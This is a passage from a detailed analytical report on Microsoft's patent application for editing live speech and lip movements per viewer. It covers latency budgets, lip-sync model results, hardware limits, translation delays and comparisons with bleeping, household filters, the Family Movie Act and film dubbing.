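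Most of these systems redraw a whole clip. FacEDiT, the model by Kim and colleagues, regenerates only the edited stretch, using the movement on either side as a guide, so it is the closest match to what Microsoft describes. The researchers tested it on 250 edits and measured how abruptly the motion changed at the joins, with lower scores meaning smoother motion. FacEDiT scored 0.80, compared with 1.18 for Wav2Lip and 1.40 for LatentSync. Thirty people then ranked four systems' results on 20 samples, and FacEDiT's average rank was 1.22 for overall quality and 1.23 for the joins.

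This is good evidence that a model built for short edits outperforms general lip-resynchronization models, which the researchers had to adapt for the test. It is weaker evidence that viewers wouldn't notice the edits, because nobody in the study compared them with unedited video. Only 34 of the 250 edits changed three words or fewer, as most edits by Microsoft's system would.

### When the new word is longer or shorter

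In the child's version of the bridge sentence, the system replaces "y'all" with "everyone". Suppose "y'all" lasts 0.4 seconds and "everyone" lasts 0.7. At 30 frames a second, the old word takes up 12 frames and the new one 21, so the new word needs 9 more frames. *Jumpcut Smoothing* (Bendel, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that editing audio almost always changes its length.

The system could speed up the speech, but fitting "everyone" into 0.4 seconds would make it 1.75 times as fast, which would sound rushed. The system could instead spread the change over "everyone" and the next 2.6 seconds of speech, fitting 3.3 seconds of sound into 3.0, a speed-up of only 10%. Few listeners would notice, but the system would have to redraw the lips in 90 frames, mostly for words that no rule had marked.

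The system could also take the time from a pause. If the speaker stops for 0.35 seconds after "y'all", the new word can run 0.3 seconds into the silence. The video stays the same length, and the system redraws the mouth in only 21 frames. This is probably the best choice for a live feed, but it works only if there is a pause in the right place. It can also spoil the delivery if the speaker paused for effect.

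The last option is to add 9 frames. Repeating existing frames would freeze the speaker for a moment. Kim and colleagues instead stretch the footage by estimating how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Flynn and colleagues insert frames of pure noise and have the network generate the whole picture, including the head, hands and background. Their compressed format handles video in groups of eight frames, so it can't add exactly nine. The speech model could easily make "everyone" a thirtieth of a second shorter, so that eight would be enough. In a live feed, however, the added frames would delay everything after them by 0.3 seconds.

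A deleted "um" causes the opposite problem. If it lasts 0.4 seconds, cutting it removes 12 frames, and the speaker's head suddenly changes position, which editors call a jump cut. An earlier system from the University of Washington and Adobe Research, described in *Jump Cut Smoothing for Talking Heads*, removes filler words and hides the jump by tracking points on the face and body and moving them gradually from one position to the other. Bendel and colleagues use a video model to generate a short transition from the frames on both sides of the cut, then correct the mouth with their lip model. Flynn and colleagues add noise to the frames next to the cut and regenerate them.

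These methods suit a finished recording, which can become shorter, but in a live feed each cut shortens the delay between the event and the broadcast. A viewer five seconds behind the event would be 4.6 seconds behind after one such cut. If the speaker said "um" ten times a minute, the delay would run out in 75 seconds and the system would have nothing left to show. It would do better to keep the 12 frames, replace the "um" with the room's background sound and redraw the mouth closed. The head would then move naturally and the timing wouldn't change. But the viewer would get a silent pause in place of the "um", and speakers often pause around an "um" already, so the gap might look strange.

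Deleting a filler word sometimes frees the time that a longer replacement word needs. The bridge sentence begins "Um, y'all". Deleting "um" frees 0.4 seconds, and "everyone" needs 0.3 of that. The system could start "everyone" early and redraw the mouth in the 24 frames of the two old words, without adding or removing any. The version for the adult in Houston keeps "y'all", so it would need the silent pause in place of "um".

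### Turned heads, covered mouths and noisy rooms

Most of the results above come from audiobooks or clear video of one person facing the camera, and live events are harder. Cai, Ma and Huang (2026) write in *ComplexSync* that leading lip models often produce visible faults or wrong lip movements when something covers part of the face or the lighting changes sharply. No test set of such difficult videos existed, so they built one with more than 200 and trained a model for these scenes that runs at over 70 frames a second. Kim and colleagues report that FacEDiT can fail when the speaker is in extreme profile, turns quickly or has much of the face covered.

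Models that blank out the lower face have particular trouble when a hand or microphone is in front of the mouth, because they blank that out too and have to regenerate it. X-Dub avoids this by giving the network the full, unmasked video. According to *TBDub* (2026), which builds on X-Dub, this helps with difficult poses and covered faces, but it also lets the network change parts of the picture that should stay the same. In a news broadcast, a change to the background could matter more than the edited word.

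With several speakers, the system has to identify whose mouth to redraw. If two people talk at once, it has to replace one voice and keep the other. This differs from the task Ren and colleagues trained on, in which a single reader speaks. Even in ordinary editing, Descript's tool works only on sound when a recording has multiple tracks, according to the help page *Smooth jump cuts*.

Steady background noise is manageable. A speech model can continue the hum of an air conditioner using the few seconds of audio around the gap. It can't reconstruct a cough or clapping that began during the missing word, so it would erase that sound or cut it off halfway. Software that separates the voice from the other sounds before editing would help, though the separation is never perfect in a loud hall.

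Audience reactions are more difficult, because the people in the room respond to the original words. If "this damn bridge" gets a laugh, the child in Leeds will hear the crowd laugh at "this bridge". The speaker's gestures can also reveal an edit. A speaker who holds up five fingers for "fifty million" will still have them up when the new voice says "fifteen", and Kim and colleagues state that their model doesn't generate gestures to match the speech. To hide such edits completely, the system would have to change the speaker's hands, the laughter and perhaps the audience's faces.

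Mark lists switching to another camera among the application's ideas. That would avoid some of this, since a shot that doesn't show the speaker's face needs no new lip movements. A person could also check each edit, as Descript's users can when they play back a smoothed cut and then try again or restore the original. But a viewer's phone would have to accept or reject the edit by itself, within seconds.

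## What a delay of a few seconds allows, including live translation

According to Patentlyze, the application defines "near-real-time" as within a few seconds, roughly 1 to 10. That is far too slow for a conversation. *Generative AI for Video Translation* (Rafiei Oskooei, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) describes conversation as sensitive to delays of more than a few hundred milliseconds. Software for calls, such as the noise suppression in Teams, therefore has to process sound almost instantly, before the speaker has finished the sentence. Ten seconds is also far too short for ordinary editing, in which a person has the whole recording and can spend an hour on one word. But the delay suits a broadcast speech or concert, because someone watching at home won't notice that the feed is five seconds behind unless they hear the event sooner from another source.

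### Why the software has to hold back the feed

Some delay would be unavoidable even with a perfect recogniser and an infinitely fast computer. The frames just before a changed word are part of the transition to it, so the system can't release them until it has identified the word that follows. For a short word, this delays the feed by perhaps 0.6 seconds.

The meaning of a word can also depend on what comes after it. Software that removes swearing for a child has to wait for the word after "bloody", because "bloody nose" is a description and "bloody nuisance" is swearing. Slips of the tongue can take longer to resolve. A speaker whose script has "Thursday" might say, "We meet on Tuesday, sorry, Thursday." If the software corrected the first day as soon as it found the mismatch, the viewer would hear "We meet on Thursday, sorry, Thursday", which is worse than the original. Waiting another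 second or so would let the software detect the speaker's own correction and leave the sentence alone.

Live captions have the same problem, but a captioning program can change a word on the screen after the viewer has read it. Nobody can take back speech that the viewer has already heard, so the system has to settle each edit before it releases the sound. (Human censors use a broadcast delay for the same reason.)

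The delay also has to stay roughly constant. If most edits take two seconds and a few take six, the system can't switch between those delays without freezing the picture or skipping part of the speech. It would have to run the whole broadcast six seconds behind, or let the original words through whenever an edit took too long. That would be harmless if the word was "um", but not if it was a swear word that a parent relied on the system to remove.

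### Adding up the delay for one word

Replacing "y'all" with "everyone" in the bridge example gives a rough idea of the total time. Researchers and companies have published speeds for most of the steps, but nobody has reported running these particular parts together.

Kyutai's live speech recogniser runs about 2.5 seconds behind the speaker. Speech generation is much faster. According to Microsoft's page *MAI-Voice-1*, the text-to-speech model of that name has a delay of under 100 milliseconds and can generate a minute of audio in less than a second on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The model isn't designed to fill a gap in a recording, so a speech-editing model may be somewhat slower.

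Redrawing the mouth used to be the bottleneck. Most of the better lip models process a whole clip at once, generating the images by removing noise in 20 to 50 steps. In *Lip Forcing*, Cho, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to approximate in two steps what a much larger one does in 50. Their model generates nine frames first and then 12 at a time, guided only by earlier frames, so it doesn't need the rest of the video. The smaller of their two versions produces 31.6 frames a second on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, which is faster than the 25 frames a second at which the test videos play.

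The paper gives the wait for the first frames as 0.32 milliseconds, but this must be 0.32 seconds. The same table lists a wait of "45.36" for a model that makes 1.79 frames a second, and that model would need about 45 seconds to make a full 81-frame clip. The paper's timings also leave out finding the face, preparing the audio and pasting the new mouth into the original picture.

| Step | Seconds | Basis |
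|---|---|---|
| Transition before the word, and the word itself | 0.6 | Assumption |
| Recognising the word | 2.5 | Kyutai's live recogniser |
| Choosing the edit with a language model | 0.5 | Estimate |
| Generating the new speech | 0.1 | MAI-Voice-1 |
| Redrawing the first frames | 0.3 | Cho and colleagues |
| Finding the face and pasting in the mouth | 0.2 | Estimate |
| Reserve for slow moments | 0.5 | Estimate |
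| **Total** | **4.7** | |

The later frames do not add to the total delay as long as the model produces them faster than the viewer watches them. The total leaves out the ordinary delay of sending a live stream over the internet, which is often several seconds.

Speech recognition accounts for more than half of the delay, mostly because the system deliberately waits for more speech. A faster chip would not shorten that wait, and doubling the speed of the lip model would save only about 0.15 seconds.

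A working audio-only system has a similar delay. Chung and Chen's *SPARC*, presented in 2025, describes software that compares live speech with a script, finds misspoken words and replaces them in a copy of the speaker's voice. Each correction takes about three seconds, including up to 1.5 for speech recognition. Twenty people rated two edited and two unedited clips, and their ratings of the two kinds showed no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that the edits were inaudible, because a test with so few clips could easily have missed a real difference, and one of the unedited clips got the lowest rating.

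A one-second delay, the shortest in Microsoft's range, is not enough for this edit. The word and the transition before it, the new speech and the first redrawn frames together take 1.0 seconds, which leaves no time to recognise the word. A system could still mute an "um" that it detects by its sound, if it didn't change the lip movements. It could also prepare replacements in advance when a speaker reads from a script, though it would still have to find the right moment to insert them.

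To fit the edit into three seconds, the recogniser would have to respond in about 0.8 seconds. In that time, someone speaking at 150 words a minute says about two more words. The system could distinguish "bloody nose" from "bloody nuisance", but it would often miss a speaker's correction and would make more recognition errors. A three-second delay therefore suits replacing words on a fixed list, such as swear words and "gonna".

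A ten-second delay leaves 5.3 seconds to spare, enough for about 13 more words. The system could usually wait for the end of the sentence, and it might have time for an internet search. It could also check the result by running a recogniser over the new speech and SyncNet over the new lips, then try again or restore the original if either result was poor. I expect most of the more ambitious edits on Microsoft's list to need a delay near this end of the range.

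### Phones, tablets, cameras and glasses

Patentlyze reports that phones, tablets, video cameras and AR glasses could do this work with their own chips, but the published live results come from much more powerful hardware. Two of those results come from prototypes that translate speech and redraw the lips to match, built by overlapping teams at Yildiz Technical University in Istanbul. One is the system by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues. *Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism for Real-Time Multilingual Lip Synchronization in Video Communication Systems* (Caglar, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, 2025) describes the other.

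| Hardware | Task | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (data centre) | Lips only, Cho and colleagues | 31.6 frames a second |
| Nvidia A100 (data centre) | Translation and lips, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | 3-second clip in 2.3 seconds |
| Nvidia T4 (older data centre) | Translation and lips, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | 8-second clip in 12.7 seconds |
| Nvidia RTX 4060 (laptop) | Translation and lips, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | 8-second clip in 6.6 seconds |
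| Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti (laptop) | Translation and lips, Caglar and colleagues | 8-second clip in 7.9 seconds |

The laptops can keep up partly because both prototypes use Wav2Lip, the fast but blurry model from 2020. Caglar and colleagues cut its processing time to about one millisecond per frame. A phone chip could be 30 times slower than their laptop's and still redraw 30 frames a second, so a phone could probably run a crude version of the lip step. Viewers would notice the difference, though. The 30 people who tested the other prototype rated its visual quality about 3.3 out of 5 and its voice 4.6.

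The better lip models are still far from running on a phone. The smaller version of Cho and colleagues' model uses 8.8 gigabytes of memory, and many phones have only 8 to 16 in total. An H100 GPU can draw up to 700 watts, while a phone can sustain only a few before it overheats. Glasses have even smaller batteries. Caglar and colleagues suggest that small devices could run their system in real time, but they leave to future work any tests on devices with 2 to 4 gigabytes of memory. On-device processing of good-quality video was therefore a prediction when Microsoft filed its application, and it still seems to be one in late 2026.

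A device could share the work with a server. Daftari and Rajotiya (2026), in *A Generative System for Real-Time Audio Dubbing with Voice and Emotion Transfer*, propose this for dubbing sound, with a phone or a pair of AR glasses separating the dialogue from the background noise. A phone could also make the edits that don't need a new picture, while a data centre alters the lip movements.

Microsoft has good reason to want the work done on the device, because making personal versions centrally is expensive. In *StreamWise*, a Microsoft study, Qiu, Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated podcast videos live for just under $45 per ten minutes. Their system makes the whole video from scratch, so redrawing only a mouth should cost much less, but even a small fraction of that sum is a lot to spend on each of a million viewers.

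However, viewers can share versions. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues run one translation for each language chosen, regardless of how many people are listening. For single-word edits, a server could make one clip with "everyone" in place of "y'all" and send it to every viewer whose profile requires it. The phone would only have to choose between clips, which takes very little computing power.

### When the speaker is in the same room

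AR glasses work well enough for a distant event, because they can show the edited feed like any other screen. But a wearer sitting in the hall also sees and hears the speaker directly, and software cannot delay that light and sound.

See-through glasses normally add light to the wearer's view and can't remove the speaker's real mouth from it. An edited mouth over the speaker's face would also be about five seconds late, so it would form one sentence while the speaker was saying the next. The glasses could show the edited speaker in a separate window, but the wearer would then see both versions. Noise-cancelling earphones would muffle the original voice but wouldn't reliably block it in a loud hall, so a child in the audience would probably hear "damn" several seconds before the glasses played the clean version.

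A headset that covers the eyes and shows the room through cameras could delay everything, but a person who sees the room five seconds late can't safely walk around in it. For people in the same room as the speaker, translation is the most practical use, though the speaker's lips wouldn't match the translated words. Listeners who don't understand the original speech lose little by hearing it faintly, and people at international conferences already listen to interpreters who run a few seconds behind.

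### The translation claim

Under the second independent claim, the system translates speech only if the speaker's language is missing from the viewer's profile. It then replaces the speech with a translation and, as Patentlyze describes it, redraws the lips to match. A viewer who lists only English would hear a French speech in English, while one who lists both languages would hear the original. Applied literally, this rule would cause trouble when an English speaker uses a foreign name or a phrase such as "déjà vu", which few viewers need translated.

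Translating a speech takes much more work than replacing a word. After a one-word edit, the original video resumes and the system can catch up, but during a translation the system has to redraw the mouth almost continuously. The live-speed model by Cho and colleagues generates 31.6 frames a second, which is barely fast enough for a broadcast at 30 frames a second and much too slow for one at 60.

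The live-speed version's picture also gets worse over time. Its FID, a measure of the quality of individual frames for which lower is better, was 6.8 on clips of about three seconds and 24.0 on videos of up to six minutes. The researchers' larger version scored 4.3 on the long videos but produces only 15 frames a second. Like the other lip models, the live-speed version loses some synchronization when the speech is somebody else's, and its Sync-C fell from 6.9 to 5.3.

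### Why translation has to wait

Word order puts a limit on how quickly anyone can translate. A German speaker might say:

*Der Minister hat den Vertrag mit Frankreich gestern Abend nicht unterschrieben.*

The German sentence "Der Minister hat den Vertrag mit Frankreich gestern Abend nicht unterschrieben" is, word for word, "The minister has the treaty with France yesterday evening not signed." In normal English order, it is "The minister did not sign the treaty with France yesterday evening." English needs "did not sign" straight after "the minister", but the German speaker leaves "nicht unterschrieben" ("not signed") until the end. At 150 words a minute, the translator hears "Minister" after 0.8 seconds and "unterschrieben" after 4.4, so a translator using normal English order has to pause for about 3.6 seconds.

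A translator can shorten the wait by starting with another part of the sentence, such as "On the treaty with France, the minister...", or by guessing the verb. Ministers usually sign treaties, so a system that guessed would probably choose "signed" here, and the viewer would hear the opposite of what the speaker said.

Caglar and colleagues' prototype waits for the end of the sentence. It looks for half a second of silence, and then a language model checks whether the words so far form a complete sentence. If the speaker doesn't pause, the system cuts the speech after ten seconds. On 500 English sentences translated into Spanish, the language model's check raised the share of complete sentences to 93%, from 71% when the system cut at every pause. The translations' average score on COMET, an automatic measure of quality that tracks human ratings, rose from 0.75 to 0.90.

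The prototype takes 4.9 seconds to process a three-second clip and 7.9 seconds to process an eight-second one. These times must exclude recording, because the eight-second clip took less time to process than to say. A viewer therefore hears the start of a three-second sentence about 7.9 seconds late, and the start of an eight-second sentence about 15.9 seconds late. Only sentences of up to about four seconds, or ten words, fit within Microsoft's ten-second limit, and the German sentence would just miss it.

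A data-centre GPU leaves more time to spare. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues tested German-to-English translation on an A100, and at the speeds they measured, the same sentence would reach the viewer after about seven seconds. But their system cuts speech into fixed-length pieces, so it could easily separate "hat" from "unterschrieben".

They define the condition for smooth playback as a ratio:

τ(t) = p(t) / t

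Here t is the length of a piece of video and p(t) is the time needed to process it. If τ is above 1, the system falls further behind with every piece. Short pieces are less efficient because each piece adds a fixed amount of processing time. On the RTX 4060 laptop, τ was 1.14 for five-second pieces and 0.82 for eight-second ones, so the laptop can keep up only with the eight-second pieces, which put the viewer about 14.6 seconds behind. The translation is continuous, but it isn't near real time as Microsoft defines it.

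Viewers may not mind such a wait. Thirty people rated the acceptability of a 6.6-second delay before playback at 4.6 out of 5, and a 12.7-second delay at 4.2. But the question reminded them of the benefit of smooth video, and they were watching short clips. They might have been less patient during a football match, or while waiting to answer somebody.

### Current services for live translation

Newer translation systems start speaking before the speaker finishes a sentence, and they learn from examples how long to wait. Kyutai's Hibiki, released in February 2025, translates French speech into English this way, and a smaller version can run on a phone. Meta reported a delay of about two seconds for SeamlessStreaming in 2023. Google reported a similar delay in November 2025 for a model that keeps the speaker's own voice. These delays are typical, but they can be longer when a German verb comes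 late in the sentence. All three systems produce audio and do not change the video.

Microsoft also already sells live speech translation through Interpreter, a feature of Teams. Microsoft (2025) described it in an article dated 17 April 2025, 12 days before the company filed the patent application. Each participant chooses a language and hears the others in it after what the company calls a "small delay". The processing takes place in Microsoft's cloud. Interpreter imitates a speaker's voice only if the speaker consents, and otherwise uses a standard one. Participants can hear the original voice along with the translation and adjust the balance between them.

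Microsoft later opened the same technology to outside developers, with automatic detection of 76 input languages. It advertises "ultra-low latency near human parity", which is too vague to use in estimating the total delay. Interpreter does much of the audio work that the translation claim requires, but Microsoft describes it as a voice service and doesn't mention lip movements.

Most companies that match speakers' lips to translated speech have started with recorded video. Meta began offering this in August 2025 to creators who dub their Reels between English and Spanish. AKOOL, a California company that uses Microsoft's cloud, sells video translation and lip-syncing to businesses. In *Breaking bottlenecks*, a promotional profile Microsoft published in November 2025, AKOOL's founder Jeff Lu said he expected the breakthrough from recorded to live video in the coming year. TechSpot similarly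 contrasts YouTube, which translates the audio of videos, with Microsoft's proposal to translate livestreams with matching lips. The Istanbul prototypes can translate speech and match the lips at the same time on a laptop, but the mouth is blurry and the delay often exceeds ten seconds.

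## How the proposal differs from bleeping, filtering and dubbing

Broadcasters bleep swear words, households filter films, and studios dub them into other languages. Like Microsoft's proposal, all three practices change what an audience hears. The proposal and these practices differ in who orders the change, whether viewers can notice it, whether it removes or replaces words, and whether everyone gets the same version.

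### Bleeping and the broadcast delay

To bleep a live programme, a broadcaster delays it by a few seconds, traditionally about seven in the United States. Someone listens to the undelayed sound and presses a button when they hear a banned word, which covers it with a tone before it airs. At many radio stations, the button instead deletes the stored seconds and jumps to the live sound, and the equipment then gradually rebuilds the delay. With either method, the broadcaster decides on the change and the whole audience gets the same version. The tone also makes it obvious that a word is missing.

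Microsoft applied for a patent on automating this job, *Automatic censorship of audio data for broadcast*, in October 2004 and received it in October 2008. This is the older patent on censoring speech that The Escapist quoted. The inventor, Danieli (2008), gives the example of voice chat in online games, where nobody could employ enough people to monitor every conversation.

Danieli's software first breaks the sound into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. It then builds a lattice, a network of the words that those sounds could form, and gives each word a probability, a start time and an end time. For the phrase "please be quite sure", the candidates for the first word are "please", "pleas" and "plea", and those for the second include "be", "bee" and "beak". The software picks the most probable sequence and compares it with a list of unwanted words. It alters a word on the list if

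p > T

where p is the probability that the speaker said that word and T is the word's threshold. The most offensive words get the lowest thresholds, because Danieli would rather censor a harmless word by mistake than let a very offensive one through.

The threshold, T, also falls when a speaker swears often. In an invented example, T is 0.7 for "damn", and the software puts the probability of "damn" at 0.6 and of "dam" at 0.4, so it leaves the word alone. If the speaker has already sworn several times and T has dropped to 0.5, the software censors the word. This is sensible for people who swear a lot, but the software counts its own false alarms as swearing, so a few mistakes can lower the threshold and lead to more. Danieli tries to limit this effect with a Poisson distribution, a formula for how many random events to expect in a given time, so that one cluster of swear words doesn't lower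 the threshold too much.

In another version, the software compares the phonemes in the speech directly with those of the unwanted words, without identifying the words spoken. Danieli expected this to be more accurate, but it can't distinguish "damn" from "dam" because they have the same phonemes. Danieli reports a test of the version that compares whole words, but gives no error rates.

When the software finds an unwanted word, it can mute it, turn down the volume, bleep it, or replace it with an acceptable word. It builds the replacement from phonemes the speaker uttered earlier, so "God" and "damn" become "gosh" and "darn" in the speaker's own voice. Microsoft had therefore described automatic word replacement more than 20 years before the 2025 application, but the earlier software did not change the picture.

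Danieli suggests replacing words in film soundtracks but recommends a bleep for a live interview, "to make it clear that the person speaking uttered an expletive". By contrast, the transitions in Microsoft's 2025 application are meant to hide the join between original and altered speech in live broadcasts.

The 2004 system also adapts to its audience, but only in a general way. Its list and thresholds can depend on the time of day, the type of event, the likely audience and the speaker. Danieli would censor politicians lightly, reasoning that they should be responsible for their choice of words, and rappers more strictly. The software can run on a listener's own device, but Danieli prefers a central computer that sends everyone the same censored sound, except in private chats.

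Danieli also notes that the list can contain any word, not just profanity. As early as 2008, GigaLaw's *Microsoft gets patent for bleeping out words* passed on a warning from the technology site Ars Technica that China or another government might use the system to censor phrases such as "Tibet" or "free speech". With bleeps, listeners would at least know that a word was missing.

### Filters that a household controls

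TVGuardian, a box that went on sale in the late 1990s, searches a programme's hidden captions for swear words. When it finds one, it mutes the sound and can display a milder caption for the viewer to read instead. This works poorly on live programmes because their captions usually lag a few seconds behind the speech, so the box would mute the wrong words.

Other businesses edited films themselves. In *The Family Movie Act and Its Effect on U.S. Copyright Law*, Platt (2009) traces the trade to a video shop in American Fork, Utah, that cut a nude scene from customers' tapes of *Titanic*. Demand then spread to other conservative communities.

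ClearPlay, a Utah company, changes how a film plays without altering the film itself. It supplies a file of time codes for each film, and the viewer chooses what to avoid from categories such as language, violence, drugs and sex. The player then skips those scenes or mutes those words. Someone has to prepare the time codes in advance, so the method needs a finished film.

VidAngel offered similar choices by streaming. *Disney Enterprises v. VidAngel* (Hurwitz, 2017) describes how the company bought discs, copied the films to its servers and tagged segments under more than 80 categories. A customer bought a disc for $20, chose at least one filter, watched the stream and sold the disc back for a dollar or two less for each night they had owned it. Almost all customers sold it back, on average within five hours. If a customer filtered only the sound, VidAngel muted the word and left the picture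 unchanged, so the actor's lips still formed it.

ClearPlay and VidAngel, like Microsoft's system, can give two people different versions of the same scene. But ClearPlay and VidAngel users have asked for the changes, and they can usually tell when the sound drops out.

### What the Family Movie Act allows

The film studios sued ClearPlay, and Congress responded with the Family Movie Act, which became law in April 2005. In his statement *Hatch Introduces Family Entertainment Act*, Senator Hatch, who introduced the bill, said a primary purpose was to protect companies like ClearPlay.

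The Act added section 110(11) to U.S. copyright law (Title 17 of the U.S. Code). Under this section, members of a household do not infringe copyright when they make "limited portions" of a film's sound or picture imperceptible while watching an authorized copy at home. A company may supply software that does this if it doesn't create a fixed copy of the altered film. But "making imperceptible" does not include adding sound or images "over or in place of existing content". The bill's sponsors explained in the Congressional Record (2004) that they meant to allow only skipping and muting.

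If the child in Leeds lived in the United States and was watching a film at home, muting "damn" for them would be the kind of edit Congress had in mind. Muting "um" would probably qualify too. The House Judiciary Committee's *Family Entertainment and Copyright Act of 2005* (2005) explains that the law deliberately covers any content a viewer chooses to avoid, whether or not others find it offensive.

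Congress was less clear about how much a household may remove. The House committee thought 20 minutes of a 100-minute film would easily count as a limited portion. The Senate sponsors wrote that the removed parts must be insubstantial in both quantity and quality. Muting a few words in an hour would meet the House standard, but muting a single "not" might fail the Senate sponsors' standard if it reversed the meaning of an important sentence.

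The exemption does not cover replacing a word, because playing "everyone" where the speaker said "y'all" adds sound in place of existing sound. It also does not cover corrected figures, translations, or the redrawn lips that go with them.

Even when Microsoft's system only deletes a word, the edit would probably fall outside the exemption because the system adds material to hide it. To remove "damn" smoothly, the system fills the gap with generated background sound and draws a new mouth over the old one. A cruder filter that left a silent gap and moving lips would qualify, although viewers could easily notice the edit.

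The viewer must also choose the edits. According to the Senate sponsors, selecting preferences from the software's options is enough. A broadcaster could not use the exemption to send one altered version to all its customers, or to offer only a choice between the original and a single edited version. A settings page with switches for swearing and slang would probably meet this condition, but a profile that lists only age and location probably would not, because the viewer has not asked to avoid any particular content.

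### Whether the Act covers live broadcasts

The Act applies to "motion pictures". Open Casebook's *Copyright in the United States* reproduces the copyright law definition, which covers any series of related images that gives an impression of motion, together with any accompanying sound. A live broadcast fits this definition, and US law protects it by copyright if the broadcaster records it while sending it out. The Act also covers films transmitted to the home, such as by pay-per-view.

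The requirement of an authorized copy is a bigger obstacle. VidAngel argued that it met this requirement because it started with discs it had lawfully bought. Hurwitz and the other two appeal judges disagreed in 2017 and upheld an order that stopped the service while the case continued. They held that the filtered performance itself must come from an authorized copy, and VidAngel's streams came from a copy it had made by breaking the discs' encryption.

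In copyright law, a copy is a physical object that stores the work, such as a disc or a hard drive. A live feed comes from cameras and microphones, even if the broadcaster records it at the same time. A live broadcast therefore probably falls outside the exemption on the judges' strict reading. A programme that the station plays from its own recording, even shortly afterwards, would be more likely to qualify. The judges did not have to decide this because the VidAngel case was about films on disc.

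The exemption also covers only private home viewing, so it wouldn't apply to someone watching a phone on a train or wearing AR glasses in a lecture hall.

Microsoft's system would not necessarily infringe copyright. Jeweler (2005), in *The Family Entertainment and Copyright Act of 2005*, a briefing for Congress, stresses that a product outside the exemption is not automatically illegal. The head of the US Copyright Office had told Congress that the law was unnecessary, because existing law seemed to allow filters like ClearPlay's. But that opinion concerned skipping and muting, so it gives little support to a system that adds new speech. A broadcaster that owns the copyright could avoid the problem by giving permission. The exemption covers only copyright and trademark claims, so it would not settle any objection from the speaker.

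### Dubbing and redrawn lips

In ordinary dubbing, a distributor has actors re-record all of a film's dialogue in another language. Everyone who watches that version hears the same voices, and they can tell it is dubbed because the lips don't match.

Microsoft has also applied for a patent on dubbing software that replaces the voices in a film or programme with the viewer's own. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft wants to let you dub videos using your own voice*, the software makes a model of the viewer's voice and uses the channels of a surround-sound recording to help separate speech from background sound. The viewer can adjust the tone or have the speech translated into languages such as French or Chinese.

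The dubbing application already combines replacement speech with a separate version for each viewer. But the viewer chooses the new voice and would almost certainly recognise it. MSPoweruser doesn't mention any change to the actors' lips.

The edits to the thriller *Fall* (2022) are closer to those Microsoft proposes. Its actors swore so much that it received an R rating, which means children under 17 can see it in American cinemas only with an adult. The studio, Lionsgate, wanted the milder PG-13 rating, but the film had cost only about $3 million and its makers couldn't afford to reshoot the scenes.

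Director Scott Mann is also co-chief executive of Flawless, a London company that redraws actors' mouths to match new speech. The Next Web's *London-based Flawless AI’s ‘True Sync’ tech is a revolutionary approach* (2022) puts the number of offending words at about 35. The actors recorded substitutes such as "fricking", and Flawless's software altered their faces to fit. PetaPixel's *Deepfake Tech Used to Seamlessly Remove Profanities from Movie* (2022) reports that Flawless originally designed the software for translated films and that the filmmakers also changed a few other lines.

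The results were apparently hard to spot. The A.V. Club's *Lionsgate used deepfake tech to remove f-bombs for PG-13 rating* quotes Virginia Gardner, one of the two leads, as saying she could not tell which of her mouth movements were artificial. She was promoting the film and so was not a neutral judge, but she knew her performance well and knew that the filmmakers had changed it. The Next Web takes the film's good reviews as a sign that nobody noticed, which is weaker evidence because critics can like a film and still see a fault in it.

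Filmmakers made this kind of edit well enough for cinema screens in *Fall* in 2022, but under much easier conditions than a live broadcast. Mann told The Next Web that about 80% of the process was automatic. People did the rest and could correct a bad result before the film came out. The actors also voiced the new words themselves. Microsoft's system would have to generate both the voice and the mouth movements in a few seconds, with nobody checking the result.

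The general idea also predates Flawless. Fortune (2021) traces it to *Forrest Gump*, the 1994 film whose makers used cruder methods to give John F. Kennedy and John Lennon small parts. Mann told Fortune that Flawless had combined existing techniques with newer research from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany.

### Old parts in a new combination

| Method | Who orders the change | Can the viewer notice it? | Removes or replaces words | Same version for everyone? |
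|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual bleeping | Broadcaster | Yes | Removes | Yes |
| Microsoft's 2004 patent | Usually the broadcaster or game company | Yes, if it bleeps | Either | Usually |
| ClearPlay and VidAngel | Household | Usually | Removes | No |
| Microsoft's dubbing application | Viewer | Yes | Replaces | No |
| *Fall* | Director and studio | Hardly | Replaces | Yes |
| Microsoft's 2025 application | Unclear: viewer, broadcaster or Microsoft | Not for single words, if it works well | Either | No |

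Some of the older methods in the table make hidden edits and others offer personal versions, but none does both. Everyone who saw *Fall* in the cinema heard the same "fricking", and journalists could report the change. VidAngel's customers got different versions, but they had picked the filters. With Microsoft's system, a viewer could hear a different version of a speech from the one their neighbour hears, without having asked for it or noticing the difference.

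Broadcasters have altered live events without telling viewers before, though in ways that matter less than falsifying a speaker's words. In 2005 the House Judiciary Committee observed that sports broadcasts often contained inserted advertisements that looked like part of the stadium. Broadcasters rarely told viewers about them, and viewers could not turn them off.

Software that adapts live media to a person's profile also existed before 2025, in Microsoft's patent on communication sessions. Chung and Chen's SPARC replaces misspoken words in live speech, but only in the sound. The new element in Microsoft's application is the combination of choosing individual words in a live feed according to who is watching and replacing them in both the sound and the picture. The examiner, who rejected the original claims in July 2026, decides whether that is enough for a patent.

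## When an edit changes what the speaker said

An edit can preserve or change four things about speech. It preserves the words if the viewer could accurately quote the speaker from what they hear. It preserves the proposition, which is what the speaker claims to be true, if the edited sentence would be true in the same circumstances as the original. "It's raining" and "Il pleut" share no words but express the same proposition. The speaker's manner is how they speak, including hesitation, dialect and emotion. An edit preserves attribution if the speaker made every claim that the viewer hears them make.

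An edit can attribute words to a speaker that she never said, even if it keeps all her original claims. Suppose an economist mentions "quantitative easing" and the software adds, in her voice, "which means the central bank buys bonds". The explanation is correct, but she didn't give it. If the software instead cuts one of her sentences, viewers hear only what she said but miss one of her claims.

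The table applies these tests to edits on Microsoft's list, assuming that the software recognises every word correctly.

| Edit | Exact words | Proposition | Manner | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "um" | Nearly kept | Kept | Changed | Kept |
| Remove a stutter | Kept | Kept | Changed | Kept |
| Replace "y'all" with "everyone" | Changed | Usually kept | Changed | Usually kept |
| Replace a slur the speaker is quoting | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
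| Correct a slip of the tongue | Changed | Changed to what the speaker meant | Mostly kept | Debatable |
| Correct a false figure | Changed | Changed | Mostly kept | Changed |
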